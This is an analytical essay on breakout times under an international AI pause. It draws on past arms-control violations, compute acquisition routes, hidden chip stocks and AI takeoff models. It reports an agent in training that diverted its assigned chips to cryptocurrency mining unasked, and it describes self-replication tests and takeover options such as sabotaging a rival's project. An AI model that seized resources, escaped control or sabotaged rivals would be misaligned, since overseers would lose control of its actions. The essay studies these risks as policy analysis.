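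The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, although an official conceded in an internal note in December 1986 that it contradicted the treaty. Construction stopped in October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Two years later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation and said the leadership had taken four years to "sort out matters", according to the same paper's *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. American pressure probably helped, but so did Mikhail Gorbachev's new foreign policy. Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without regime change in the violating country.

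IAEA inspectors arrived in May 1992 to check North Korea's first declaration of its nuclear material and found signs of undeclared plutonium. According to a United Nations history, the United States supplied satellite images of two unlisted structures, apparently for nuclear waste, which North Korea had disguised by planting trees. The agency's director general raised the inconsistencies with a North Korean minister at the end of November, by the IAEA's account, and formally requested access in February 1993. North Korea refused, and on April 1 the IAEA's board found it in noncompliance and referred the case to the Security Council.

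The formal finding against North Korea came eleven months after the first inspection, which was quick, but it did not stop the program. A deal with the United States in October 1994 did, but it later collapsed. North Korea had already broken out by the time the Security Council imposed sanctions, five days after the country tested a bomb on October 9, 2006.

An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and commercial satellite photographs confirmed it that December, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Milestones*. The United States wanted to refer the case to the Security Council, but in September 2003 it agreed to back a European proposal instead, RFE/RL reported. Late that year, the IAEA's board discussed evidence that Iran had secretly enriched uranium between 1999 and 2002. The board told Iran to correct its failures but did not refer the case,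 according to the Wisconsin Project's *Key events in the lead up to and aftermath of the Iraq war*.

The delay did help produce a deal with the Europeans, under which Iran suspended most of its enrichment in 2004. But Iran resumed nuclear work in 2005, and the board voted to report it to the Council only in February 2006, according to Gulf News. The Council gave Iran until April 28 to suspend enrichment, according to DW's *Iran Nuclear Crisis Timeline*. Another deadline passed in August, and the Council voted for sanctions in December, according to Al Jazeera's *Timeline of Iran's nuclear programme* (2013). Iran kept enriching. Confirming the evidence had taken about 15 months, agreeing to send it to the Council another 27, and choosing sanctions another 10.

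The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, but it allowed tests at those ranges from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia tested its 9M729 missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher and then at shorter ranges from a mobile one, so that each test could look lawful by itself. The tests together allowed Russia to develop a banned missile, according to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a 2018 statement.

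The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that American officials had concerns about a Russian missile by 2008, began telling members of Congress in late 2011 and raised the matter with Russia in 2013. They publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014, which FAS's *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* noted was seven years after the missile's apparent first launch. Russia denied the accusation and demanded details that would reveal how the United States knew. It acknowledged that the missile existed only after Washington published the missile's Russian designation in late 2017, about a year after Russia had begun deploying it.

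Once the United States decided to act, it moved faster. In December 2018 it gave Russia 60 days to comply, then suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Leaving the treaty freed the United States to build similar missiles but did not remove the Russian ones. Iklé had thought this kind of restorative response too weak to deter anyone.

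### Slow governments, or governments that thought they had time?

In all five cases, the other governments spent longer responding than the violator had spent undetected. But these cases are famous because they went badly, and a violation that ends after a quiet complaint attracts little attention. For example, when parts of dismantled missile-defense radars turned up in the Soviet city of Gomel in 1987, the Soviets let American inspectors see them that December and destroyed them about a year later.

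The governments may also have been slow because they saw little danger in waiting. The head of the US arms control agency said in the mid-1980s that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security, the Los Angeles Times reported. James Mattis, as incoming defense secretary, told senators that the 9M729 would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", according to the Congressional Research Service. If they were right, these cases show how long governments take when delay seems safe, which may be much longer than they need. This explanation fits German rearmament less well, because delay there was disastrous and prominent people were warning by the mid-1930s that it would be.

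Governments have acted much faster in emergencies. On October 14, 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy learned of them on October 16, announced a naval blockade on October 22 and put it into force two days later. On October 28, two weeks after the photographs were taken, the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. No treaty was involved, but Kennedy had publicly warned in September against placing offensive missiles in Cuba, so his government did not have to debate whether they were acceptable. He also had clear photographs and warships close by, and he did not need a Security Council vote.

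After Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, the UN Security Council imposed a near-total trade embargo within four days. The embargo did not force Iraq to withdraw, and the American-led coalition took until mid-January 1991 to assemble its forces and attack. Carrying out the response therefore took far longer than agreeing on the first step.

A procedure that governments agree on in advance can also work on schedule. On August 28, 2025, Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council that Iran was not honoring the nuclear deal. UN sanctions returned 30 days later, as the deal provided, even though Russia and China objected. The procedure prevented delay in the Council, but the three governments had taken six years from Iran's first breaches to send the notice.

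### If breakout takes weeks

Suppose an AI violator needs six weeks to gain a decisive advantage, and detection takes two. The remaining four weeks would be enough for a response as fast as the one in the Cuban crisis, but not for the Iran deal's dispute procedure or for a coalition that has to move an army. The quickest of the five slow responses took about two years, which would be too long even for a much slower breakout. In Gan's main example, a country that secretly resumes AI development at the start of a pause needs 12 months to catch a paused rival, while one that resumes two years later needs less than six months.

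The Cuban crisis was also an easier case than an AI violation may be, because anyone shown the photographs could see what was there. AI violations may be more like the cruise missiles that worried American inspectors in the 1980s, whose nuclear and conventional versions looked identical in satellite images. A data center doing a forbidden training run may look the same from the outside as one serving customers. The compliant parties would then need other evidence, and the violator could dispute it or demand to know its source, as Russia did for five years.

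If a breakout takes six weeks, governments would have to settle beforehand what counts as a violation, who may respond, and how much proof they need. The Reagan administration took about a year to go from calling a suspected breach "almost certainly" a violation to calling it a definite one. Governments with only six weeks would have to act on "almost certainly" and accept that they will sometimes punish a party that kept the agreement.

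## How quickly could a violator add chips or factories?

A violator that already owns enough chips can break a limit on AI training within hours, while one that has to build a chip plant first needs years. The table lists the main routes to more computing power, from fastest to slowest.

| Route | Time needed | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|
| Switch declared chips to a forbidden use | Minutes to hours | Getting past monitors or locks, if there are any |
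| Rent capacity | Minutes for a few machines, perhaps weeks for a large cluster | Finding an owner with enough free chips |
| Use an undeclared stock | Hours if the chips are already running, about three weeks if they must go into a finished building | Collecting the chips beforehand without anyone noticing |
| Build a data center | Four months at the fastest, usually one to two years | Power and cooling |
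| Make chips in an existing plant | About three months, plus delivery and installation | Hundreds of processing steps that must follow one another |
| Build a chip plant | Two to four years | Building clean rooms, then installing and tuning the machines |

A violator can switch existing chips to forbidden work without buying, delivering or building anything. Data centers routinely move chips between jobs, and the same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. A violator may not even need to give the forbidden work more chips. Plan A, the US-Chinese agreement proposed in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would have companies publish their new algorithms and let a joint body decide which ones are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a defector could adopt all the banned ones almost instantly. The only real delay would come from the cameras,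 inspectors and locks the parties have put in place.

Renting can be nearly as fast for a handful of machines, which cloud companies supply within minutes. Companies also rent out large clusters. The research group Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, a giant data center in Memphis, and its competitor Anthropic as the user. Companies rarely publish how long such a handover takes, so the "perhaps weeks" in the table is a guess. The chips are already running, so most of the time probably goes into finding an owner with spare capacity and agreeing on terms.

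A violator with undeclared chips can install them in an existing building instead of waiting for a new one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Nvidia said that training on Colossus began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. The company building Colossus worked openly and had Nvidia's help, so a secret project would probably take longer.

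Colossus also holds the record for fastest construction. Epoch AI puts it at 122 days, compared with one to two years for a typical project, partly because the builders started with an empty appliance factory. The running site then grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents in five and a half months. The largest sites take longer. Among those Epoch AI tracks, reaching one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor, takes 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction, not counting time spent planning, getting permits and ordering equipment. Meta's Hyperion, which will be larger still, has a lead time of four to five years.

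New chips come more slowly, even from an existing plant. Making one takes three months, according to *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), a hostile response to Plan A by the hacker George Hotz, whose company sells driver-assistance hardware. A new design would add another year and a half to two years. The violator would also need one of the few suppliers of key components and services. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor.

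Building a new plant takes even longer. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Plants in Taiwan take about two or three years. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret plant for frontier AI chips infeasible today, but they expect this to change if a dangerous model eventually needs only simpler chips, or fewer of them.

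### Use and holdings

A cap on use can therefore fail in hours, and the violator's preparations are legal until the forbidden run starts. A cap on holdings can fail only over months or years, provided the parties have found the existing chips. The violator has to obtain extra chips, power and buildings, which the other parties could notice while the violation is still small.

The existing stock of chips is also much larger than anything a violator could quickly add to it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. A party with a tenth of that could switch 1.5 million of them to forbidden work in an afternoon. Building a second Colossus in the record time of four months would add 100,000, an increase of under 7 percent.

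Over a longer period, new production could multiply a violator's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, doubling about every seven and a half months. At that pace, a party that started level with its rival would have four times as much after 15 months if the rival added none. Growth may be slowing a little. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023.

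Seven and a half months is probably close to the fastest that a large violator could double its chips with today's industry. The whole industry doubled its chips in that time with open access to every plant, while a violator would have only the plants on its own territory and would have to hide its purchases. China, the most likely rival to the United States in such an agreement, trails it in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A small violator could double its chips much faster, since going from 100 to 200 takes one order, but it would need many more doublings to reach a large stock.

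This suggests that inspectors should look for old chips before they worry about new ones. If the parties track everything the plants produce from the day the agreement starts, a hidden stock can be no larger than what they missed that day.

### How much could be hidden?

Researchers have not traced 4.5 million frontier AI chips to an owner. About 1.1 million of these are in China, and smaller companies and unknown buyers hold the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would identify most of the owners and leave about a million chips, or 5 percent of the world total, unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, though one owner is unlikely to have all of them. They do not rule out a single concealed site with 10,000 H100-equivalents or even 100,000, although 100,000 would be hard to hide.

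Regulators may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. By September 2026, Epoch AI's tracker covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites. Governments could cover more because they can demand records, and a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

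The AI Futures Project is more optimistic, but it assumes that the US and Chinese governments would cooperate in the search. It estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). (Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped write the plan.) A country that hid the remaining 1.5 percent and used it to develop a military AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

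The plan's scenario gives a secret Chinese project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, in a world that has about 200 million at the start of 2029. That is about 0.25 percent of the world total, and about 0.5 percent of the chips used for AI research, which take up about half the total.

With one two-hundredth of the computing power, the secret project would be less than 200 times slower, because computing power brings diminishing returns. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes takeoff about five times as fast. By that rule, the project would need about 40 years to do what the world's researchers together could do in one. But a takeoff could happen inside one company, so a single company is a fairer comparison. A company with a tenth of the world's chips would have 40 times as many as the secret project and progress about 13 times as fast. The project would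 then need about 13 years to match one year of the company's progress, which is roughly in line with the AI Futures Project's figure of more than a decade.

Some readers of the plan found a decade hard to believe, because the pause in the scenario begins when superintelligence is only about a year away and the secret project could read all the published research. The reply is that work that takes companies with tens of millions of chips a year would take a project with half a million much longer. The plan also aims for progress to come more from adding chips than from improving algorithms, partly because good algorithms, unlike chips, would leak to a secret project.

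The estimate is sensitive to the size of the hidden stock. A stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents is well below 1.5 percent of the world total of 200 million, which would be 3 million. It is closer to 1.5 percent of China's stock alone, which would be 240,000 based on Forethought's figure of 8 percent for China's share of the world's computing power before the deal. The next table starts from a round ten years for a stock of 500,000 and applies the fivefold rule to other sizes.

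| Hidden stock, in H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Time to a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 0.12% | 17 years |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 10 years |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 3 years |
| 10 million | 5% | 1.2 years |

Five percent is about the share that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for today. The bottom row unrealistically puts every missing chip in the hands of one violator, but it shows how much the plan's safety depends on the search for old chips. If the search missed 3 million in one country instead of 500,000, the compliant parties would have about three years to find them, and much of that time could pass before anyone suspected anything.

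Phones and personal computers are another stock that no agreement would fully declare. Their chips are poor at this work, and training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, according to Plan A's estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Nobody could recruit that many in secret. The largest successful training run spread over many locations used proper AI chips and still reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. According to the plan, consumer devices could become a risk if their production doubles, which at current rates would happen in the mid-2030s.

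### Can AI agents get computing power by themselves?

AI agents can already rent machines, but the evidence so far is limited to small rentals. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of simulated tasks that an agent would have to master to copy itself onto new computers. The best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 kinds of task when it had ten tries. The agents could rent machines from cloud companies, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies of themselves running for long. By the end of that year, the Institute reported that the success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent.

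Today's agents are much more capable than those models, so the older models' failures are a poor guide to what an agent would find difficult now. Money is likely to be a more lasting obstacle. At roughly $30,000 a chip, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, not counting buildings or electricity. An agent would have to earn, borrow or steal money on that scale, or persuade someone rich to help. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) compares watching the AI model Claude run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

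An agent that already manages work in a data center needs no money to get more chips. Researchers at Alibaba reported around the end of 2025 that an agent they were training had diverted some of its assigned chips to mining cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do. The amounts were small and the researchers noticed, but the agent had used the fastest route in the first table without a human accomplice. If agents come to schedule the jobs in large data centers, a cap on use will depend on their behavior as well as the owners'.

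### Machines that build machines

All the times in the first table come from industries that rely on human workers. Factories run by advanced robots might multiply much faster than anything in today's economy.

The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, according to Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. Labor is a major reason it doesn't grow faster. A company can build a second factory, but it can't manufacture the people to staff it. If AI could operate robots as well as people use their hands, the company could manufacture its workers too. Robots would build machines and more robots, which would build still more, and production would grow like a population. This is the argument for an "industrial explosion".

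In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect rapid industrial growth to begin with human workers following detailed instructions from AI. This might raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from making ordinary workers as good as the best ones, threefold from running firms better, and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. After that one-time gain, growth would depend on how fast robots could build more robots. The number of robots most recently took six years to double. They estimate that, with today's machines but unlimited AI to control them, the next doublings could take about a year each.

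They reach that figure in two ways. American manufacturers produce goods worth about half the value of their buildings and machines each year, so if they made nothing but buildings and machines they could double them in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The other approach begins with a single robot that costs $100,000. If it works day and night at twice the pace of an ordinary laborer, it does $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. But robots also need factories, and putting up new ones in a matter of weeks would be extremely expensive, which pushes the doubling time to between one and two years. Free AI labor might bring it back to about one. (They call the work a rough note, and in one place the estimate becomes "a few years".)

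Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses more detailed data from US government tables, which show what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 and what equipment each one owned. He calculates how fast an economy could grow if it put everything it made into expanding itself and needed no human labor. He finds that output would double about once a year. It would still double in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things.

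Most of the difference from today's growth rate comes from reinvestment. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of what they invest replaces worn-out equipment. By Binder's calculation, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

The two estimates agree, but they aren't fully independent, because both rest largely on how much American industry produces with its existing equipment. Both also make the very large assumption that AI can do essentially all the work people do, including physical work. Binder doesn't think current systems are close to that. Even once AI can do this work, the first doubling of the whole economy would take several years, because hardly any of the robots needed exist yet and the machine tools for making them are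 scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and then two more to double again.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as manufacturers learn. In many industries, costs halve after a certain number of doublings in output, and robots that cost half as much to build can multiply twice as fast. They think the growth rate of robots would double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it doubled after every three, starting from one doubling a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. After a little over five years there would be 512 times as many robots, and the next doubling would take about six weeks.

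They put the eventual limit on doubling time at days or weeks, by analogy with animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so animals with brains can evidently reproduce that fast. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, also discusses the case for weekly doubling. Nobody has designed a machine that can copy itself this quickly, and unlike an animal, it would have to make computer chips.

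### What these speeds mean for a cap on factories

The next table applies the breakout formula to these estimates, again assuming that four times the rival's stock is decisive and that the rival stays at the cap. The middle column is for a violator that starts level with its rival. The last column is for one that starts with secret factories equal to 1 percent of its rival's and so must grow 400-fold.

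| Doubling time | Breakout from a level start | Breakout from a 1 percent start |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years (robots recently) | 12 years | 52 years |
| 2 years (Binder, without fossil fuels) | 4 years | 17 years |
| 1 year (both estimates, today's technology) | 2 years | 8.6 years |
| 6 weeks (rats) | 12 weeks | 1 year |
| 1 week | 2 weeks | 9 weeks |

With yearly doubling, a violator that starts level breaks out in two years, which is about how long even the quickest of the five slow responses to past arms violations took. A violator that had to begin with a small secret base would need more than eight years, and by the end it would have to hide hundreds of times as many factories as at the start. If its growth accelerated as in the example above, it would need about five years.

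With weekly doubling, a violator that starts small needs nine weeks to win instead of two, and for most of that time its factories are a small fraction of everyone else's. It still has only half as many factories as its rival one week before it overtakes them, and it has won within two weeks of doing so.

### Do slow physical steps set a limit?

Geohot thinks the idea that an AI could quickly add chips or factories overrates intelligence. He cites problems such as a supplier shipping the wrong part, a component failing after 20 minutes, and a chip warping in the oven that solders it to its board. He adds that goods from China spend three weeks on a boat, which an AI cannot speed up. Chips take three months to make with people "barely in the loop", so replacing those people would save almost no time.

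The three months it takes to make a chip are a strong objection to the fastest estimates of robot growth, but only a weak one to the slower estimates. If the robot population doubles once a year, it grows by 19 percent while a batch of chips is in production, so chip plants have to start 19 percent more chips than they would if production were instant, which is a minor burden. If the population doubles every week, it grows about 8,000-fold in those 13 weeks, and the plants would have to start making chips for an economy 8,000 times the size of the one that built them. Weekly doubling is therefore impossible for machines that depend on new chips made by current methods.

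Binder's estimate already includes many of the frictions that geohot describes. It is based on what American factories bought in 2017, so it counts freight, wasted material and spare parts. The version that allows for construction delays still gives a doubling time of under two years. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even much more expensive minerals would slow growth very little. Binder also considers the case where robots never learn some of the work. If people still had to do one task in twenty, all the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short.

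The case for faster growth depends on the slow steps speeding up. Davidson and Hadshar expect later machines to be smaller and quicker to build, and a superhuman engineer might well make a chip in less than three months. But they concede that one kind of equipment that improved more slowly than the rest could hold everything back, and chip plants are an obvious candidate. To get from yearly to weekly doubling, a violator would have to speed up every step essential to its machines, including the ones that today depend on a single supplier in the Netherlands.

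## How quickly could extra computing power become a decisive lead?

A violator with extra chips still has to turn them into a lead that the others cannot reverse. The fastest way would probably be to have AI do AI research, because each better model can help develop the next one sooner. The AI Futures Project's worked example allows 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that surpasses top human experts at almost every mental task. In Gan's version of that example, half of the progress comes in the last three months.

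### The research loop

AI research needs labor and computing power. Researchers, human or artificial, think of ideas and write code, and then they need chips to find out whether the ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, represents this with an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress = constant × labor^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

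If AI multiplies the researchers' output by ten but they get no more chips, progress becomes only about 3.5 times as fast.

When AI supplies most of the research labor, improvements in software speed up further research. Suppose an improvement lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. By the equation, research then goes 46 percent faster, since 2^0.55 is about 1.46. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so the next improvement of the same size takes more work. If it takes 30 percent more, it still arrives sooner than the last one, and progress accelerates. At 60 percent more, it arrives later, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the research.

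The equation may overstate the loop's strength because it assumes labor can replace chips without limit. Researchers can answer some questions only by training a large model, and even a million clever assistants can't shorten that run by much. If research depends heavily on such experiments, the supply of chips limits how fast it can go. AI would also have to do nearly all of the work, including choosing which ideas to test, or research would have to wait for people to do the rest.

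Extra chips become more valuable as AI takes over the research. When people do the research, quadrupling the chips allows four times as many experiments and makes progress about 1.9 times as fast. When AI does it, quadrupling the chips also allows four times as many researchers, and by the equation progress becomes four times as fast. That is an upper limit, since a larger team duplicates more of its own work. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed, which is close to the first case. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, ten times the computing power makes a takeoff five times as fast, which falls between the two cases.

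### How long would a takeoff take?

The 18-month example starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with an AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes both milestones. The AI Futures Project judges that getting from the first to the second would take 18 months at full speed, and Gan fits a model to that figure.

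The model scores capability on an index, with the first milestone at 0 and the second at 1. At any moment the index rises at a rate of

(research productivity of the current model) × √(computing power used for research).

Gan assumes that research productivity rises tenfold between the milestones and that computing power doubles every six months, with half of it going to capability research. Under these assumptions, progress accelerates sharply. The first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about three. The last quarter takes only one month.

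The next table applies these equations to a violator that begins at the first milestone and works at full speed. The last column gives the estimate an observer would get by assuming that progress continues at its average pace so far.

| Months since the violation began | Share of the index covered | Time actually left | Time left at the average pace so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 12 months | 55 months |
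| 9 | 18% | 9 months | 42 months |
| 12 | 29% | 6 months | 29 months |
| 15 | 49% | 3 months | 15 months |
| 17 | 75% | 1 month | 6 months |

If inspectors find the project after a year, it will have covered less than a third of the distance but used two-thirds of the time. A response that takes four months has to begin by month 14, when the violator is 41 percent of the way. Governments that wait for the violation to look serious, as they did with Iran's enrichment, would probably start too late.

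The shape depends on the assumptions, particularly the tenfold rise in research productivity. If better models did not speed up research, and growing computing power alone drove an 18-month takeoff, the two halves would take about 11 and 7 months. If the violator could not add to its initial chips, the takeoff would take about 32 months, with the first half still taking three-quarters of that time. The index also has no natural unit. "Halfway" means only that the current model does research about three times as fast as the first model did on the same chips.

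With four times the computing power, the violator in Gan's model finishes the process in about 11 months instead of 18. A rival that started from the same milestone on the same day with the original computing power would then be a quarter of the way through, with nearly seven months left.

Other forecasts differ mainly over what the loop requires. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year, as one of its writers explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, describes a "fast" view, on which software improvements alone lead to vastly superhuman AI within months of automating AI research. On the "slow" view, AI must also automate the physical work of making chips and supplying everything that production needs, and the transition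 takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect no takeoff, because they think automated scientists would speed up research only modestly or merely keep it from stagnating.

### What the evidence of late 2026 supports

AI is getting better at the parts of research that a computer can check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's original results, this "time horizon" doubled every four months, or eightfold in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

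Models' judgment is lagging behind their coding ability, partly because developers train them by rewarding correct answers, which is easy for code but hard for choosing a research direction. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

In another of METR's tests, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing a useful evaluation is closer to real AI research, so failure at it matters more for the loop. Two tasks are limited evidence, though. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more study.

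A company can still use such models to move faster if its own researchers supply the judgment. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing data on its models, computing power and staff and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the current speedup. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

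The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

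Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Counting those chips brings AI's share of the speedup below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation, but experiments are a separate use. If chips explain much of the acceleration, a cap on them would slow it, but if AI labor explains nearly all of it, the cap would do less to slow a violator with few chips but good models.

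*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backward from METR's result to estimate how much research labor it takes to double the pace of progress. A model's capability depends on both training computation and algorithms, so if better algorithms account for the whole speedup, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labor and experiments matter equally in finding algorithms, labor must have grown by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Researchers have also used up easy ideas faster than before, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about twelve times.

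If that is right, a tenfold gain in labor has so far only doubled overall progress, so the bottlenecks are already substantial. But a violator with access to the same models would start with that gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a doubled pace is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. He also cites an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it fully by the end of that year. Such forecasts have changed a lot. As recently as December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected less help from AI along the way.

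The loop is therefore running, though people are still part of it. The evidence makes an 18-month takeoff more plausible than it was a year ago, but all of it predates the first milestone, so it can't show whether the last few months would be as fast as they are in Gan's model.

### Ahead, finished or unstoppable

Even an exact forecast of AI progress would not give a breakout time, because a violator can be ahead without having won. The lowest standard for breakout is passing the rival. If the two sides pause at the same level, a secret project meets that standard as soon as it makes any progress. In Gan's main example, the violator starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader.

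The follower would catch up in six months if it could keep up its initial pace through its own research. It takes 12 months because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that reach it from the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. A follower with more chips depends less on copying, and one with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

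A follower that passes a paused leader may gain very little. In the main example, the leader could do nothing about the violation, resume on schedule after 36 months and still finish the takeoff first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace. Gan's shorter breakout time therefore applies only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead.

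Finishing first is a stricter standard, and either extra chips or an early start can meet it. Suppose two equal parties are paused at the first milestone and one secretly resumes. The other finds out after six months and immediately resumes too, with the same computing power. Under Gan's equations, the violator finishes in month 18 and its rival a little over two months later. The rival makes up more than half of the delay because its chips multiplied while it waited, but it is only about halfway up the index when the violator finishes.

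The size of a lead measured in months therefore depends on the stage of the takeoff. Six months is a tenth of the index at the start and about 70 percent of it at the end. Whether finishing two months early is decisive depends on what the winner can do in that time.

The strictest standard is the ability to shut down the opponent's data centers, defeat its armed forces or take control of its government before it can catch up or hit back. This comes closest to what a decisive advantage means in arms control, and its timing is the hardest to estimate.

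### Could a few months be enough?

Even a short lead could be decisive, because superintelligent AI could compress a great deal of science into a short time. Cotra argues that a six-month lead in AI would probably be decisive if it produced a lead of centuries in weapons technology. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of a race to be far ahead, but it warns that a tiny group could control the world's only superintelligent AIs for some months, and that some of the options those AIs offered would amount to taking over the world. Some of these options might not require new factories. For example, a violator could break into its rival's computers or sabotage the project that was trying to catch up.

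Physical deployment is the most obvious obstacle to this. A design for a better weapon does nothing until someone has built, tested and delivered it in quantity, and with today's machines even an economy run entirely by AI might take about a year to double. *AI 2027* allows for some of this delay. Its AIs reach superintelligence in 2027, direct a rapid build-up of robots in 2028, and effectively control everything by 2030. That leaves more than two years between the end of the takeoff and control, in a scenario whose writers expect very fast progress in software. (Lifland adds that the AIs in the story are in no hurry, so it doesn't show the minimum time.)

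A decisive lead is even harder to gain over an opponent with nuclear weapons. The violator would have to destroy, block or intercept nearly all of those weapons at once, including those on submarines hidden at sea. If the opponent has ten submarines on patrol, and the violator has an independent 95 percent chance of stopping each one before it fires, the violator has about a 60 percent chance of stopping all ten. That leaves a 40 percent chance that at least one survives, with enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. A new way of tracking submarines might expose the whole fleet together, so the chances would not be independent. But the violator could hardly rehearse the attack, and it would have to trust a system that nobody had ever used.

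The American nuclear monopoly is a partial precedent. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union or stop it from building its own. The United States had few bombs at first, and its leaders did not want another war, so its four-year lead was not decisive in practice. An AI lead might be easier to use, since AI can also do the planning, spying and manufacturing, but the violator's leaders would still have to decide to attack.

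However, nuclear-armed submarines are much better at protecting a country from conquest than at stopping a rival's research. A government is unlikely to start a nuclear war over a data center that has not yet harmed anyone. By the time it feels threatened enough to do so, the violator may have moved its AIs elsewhere or built defenses around them. Secure nuclear forces could therefore protect both countries from conquest without preventing the violator's lead from becoming permanent.

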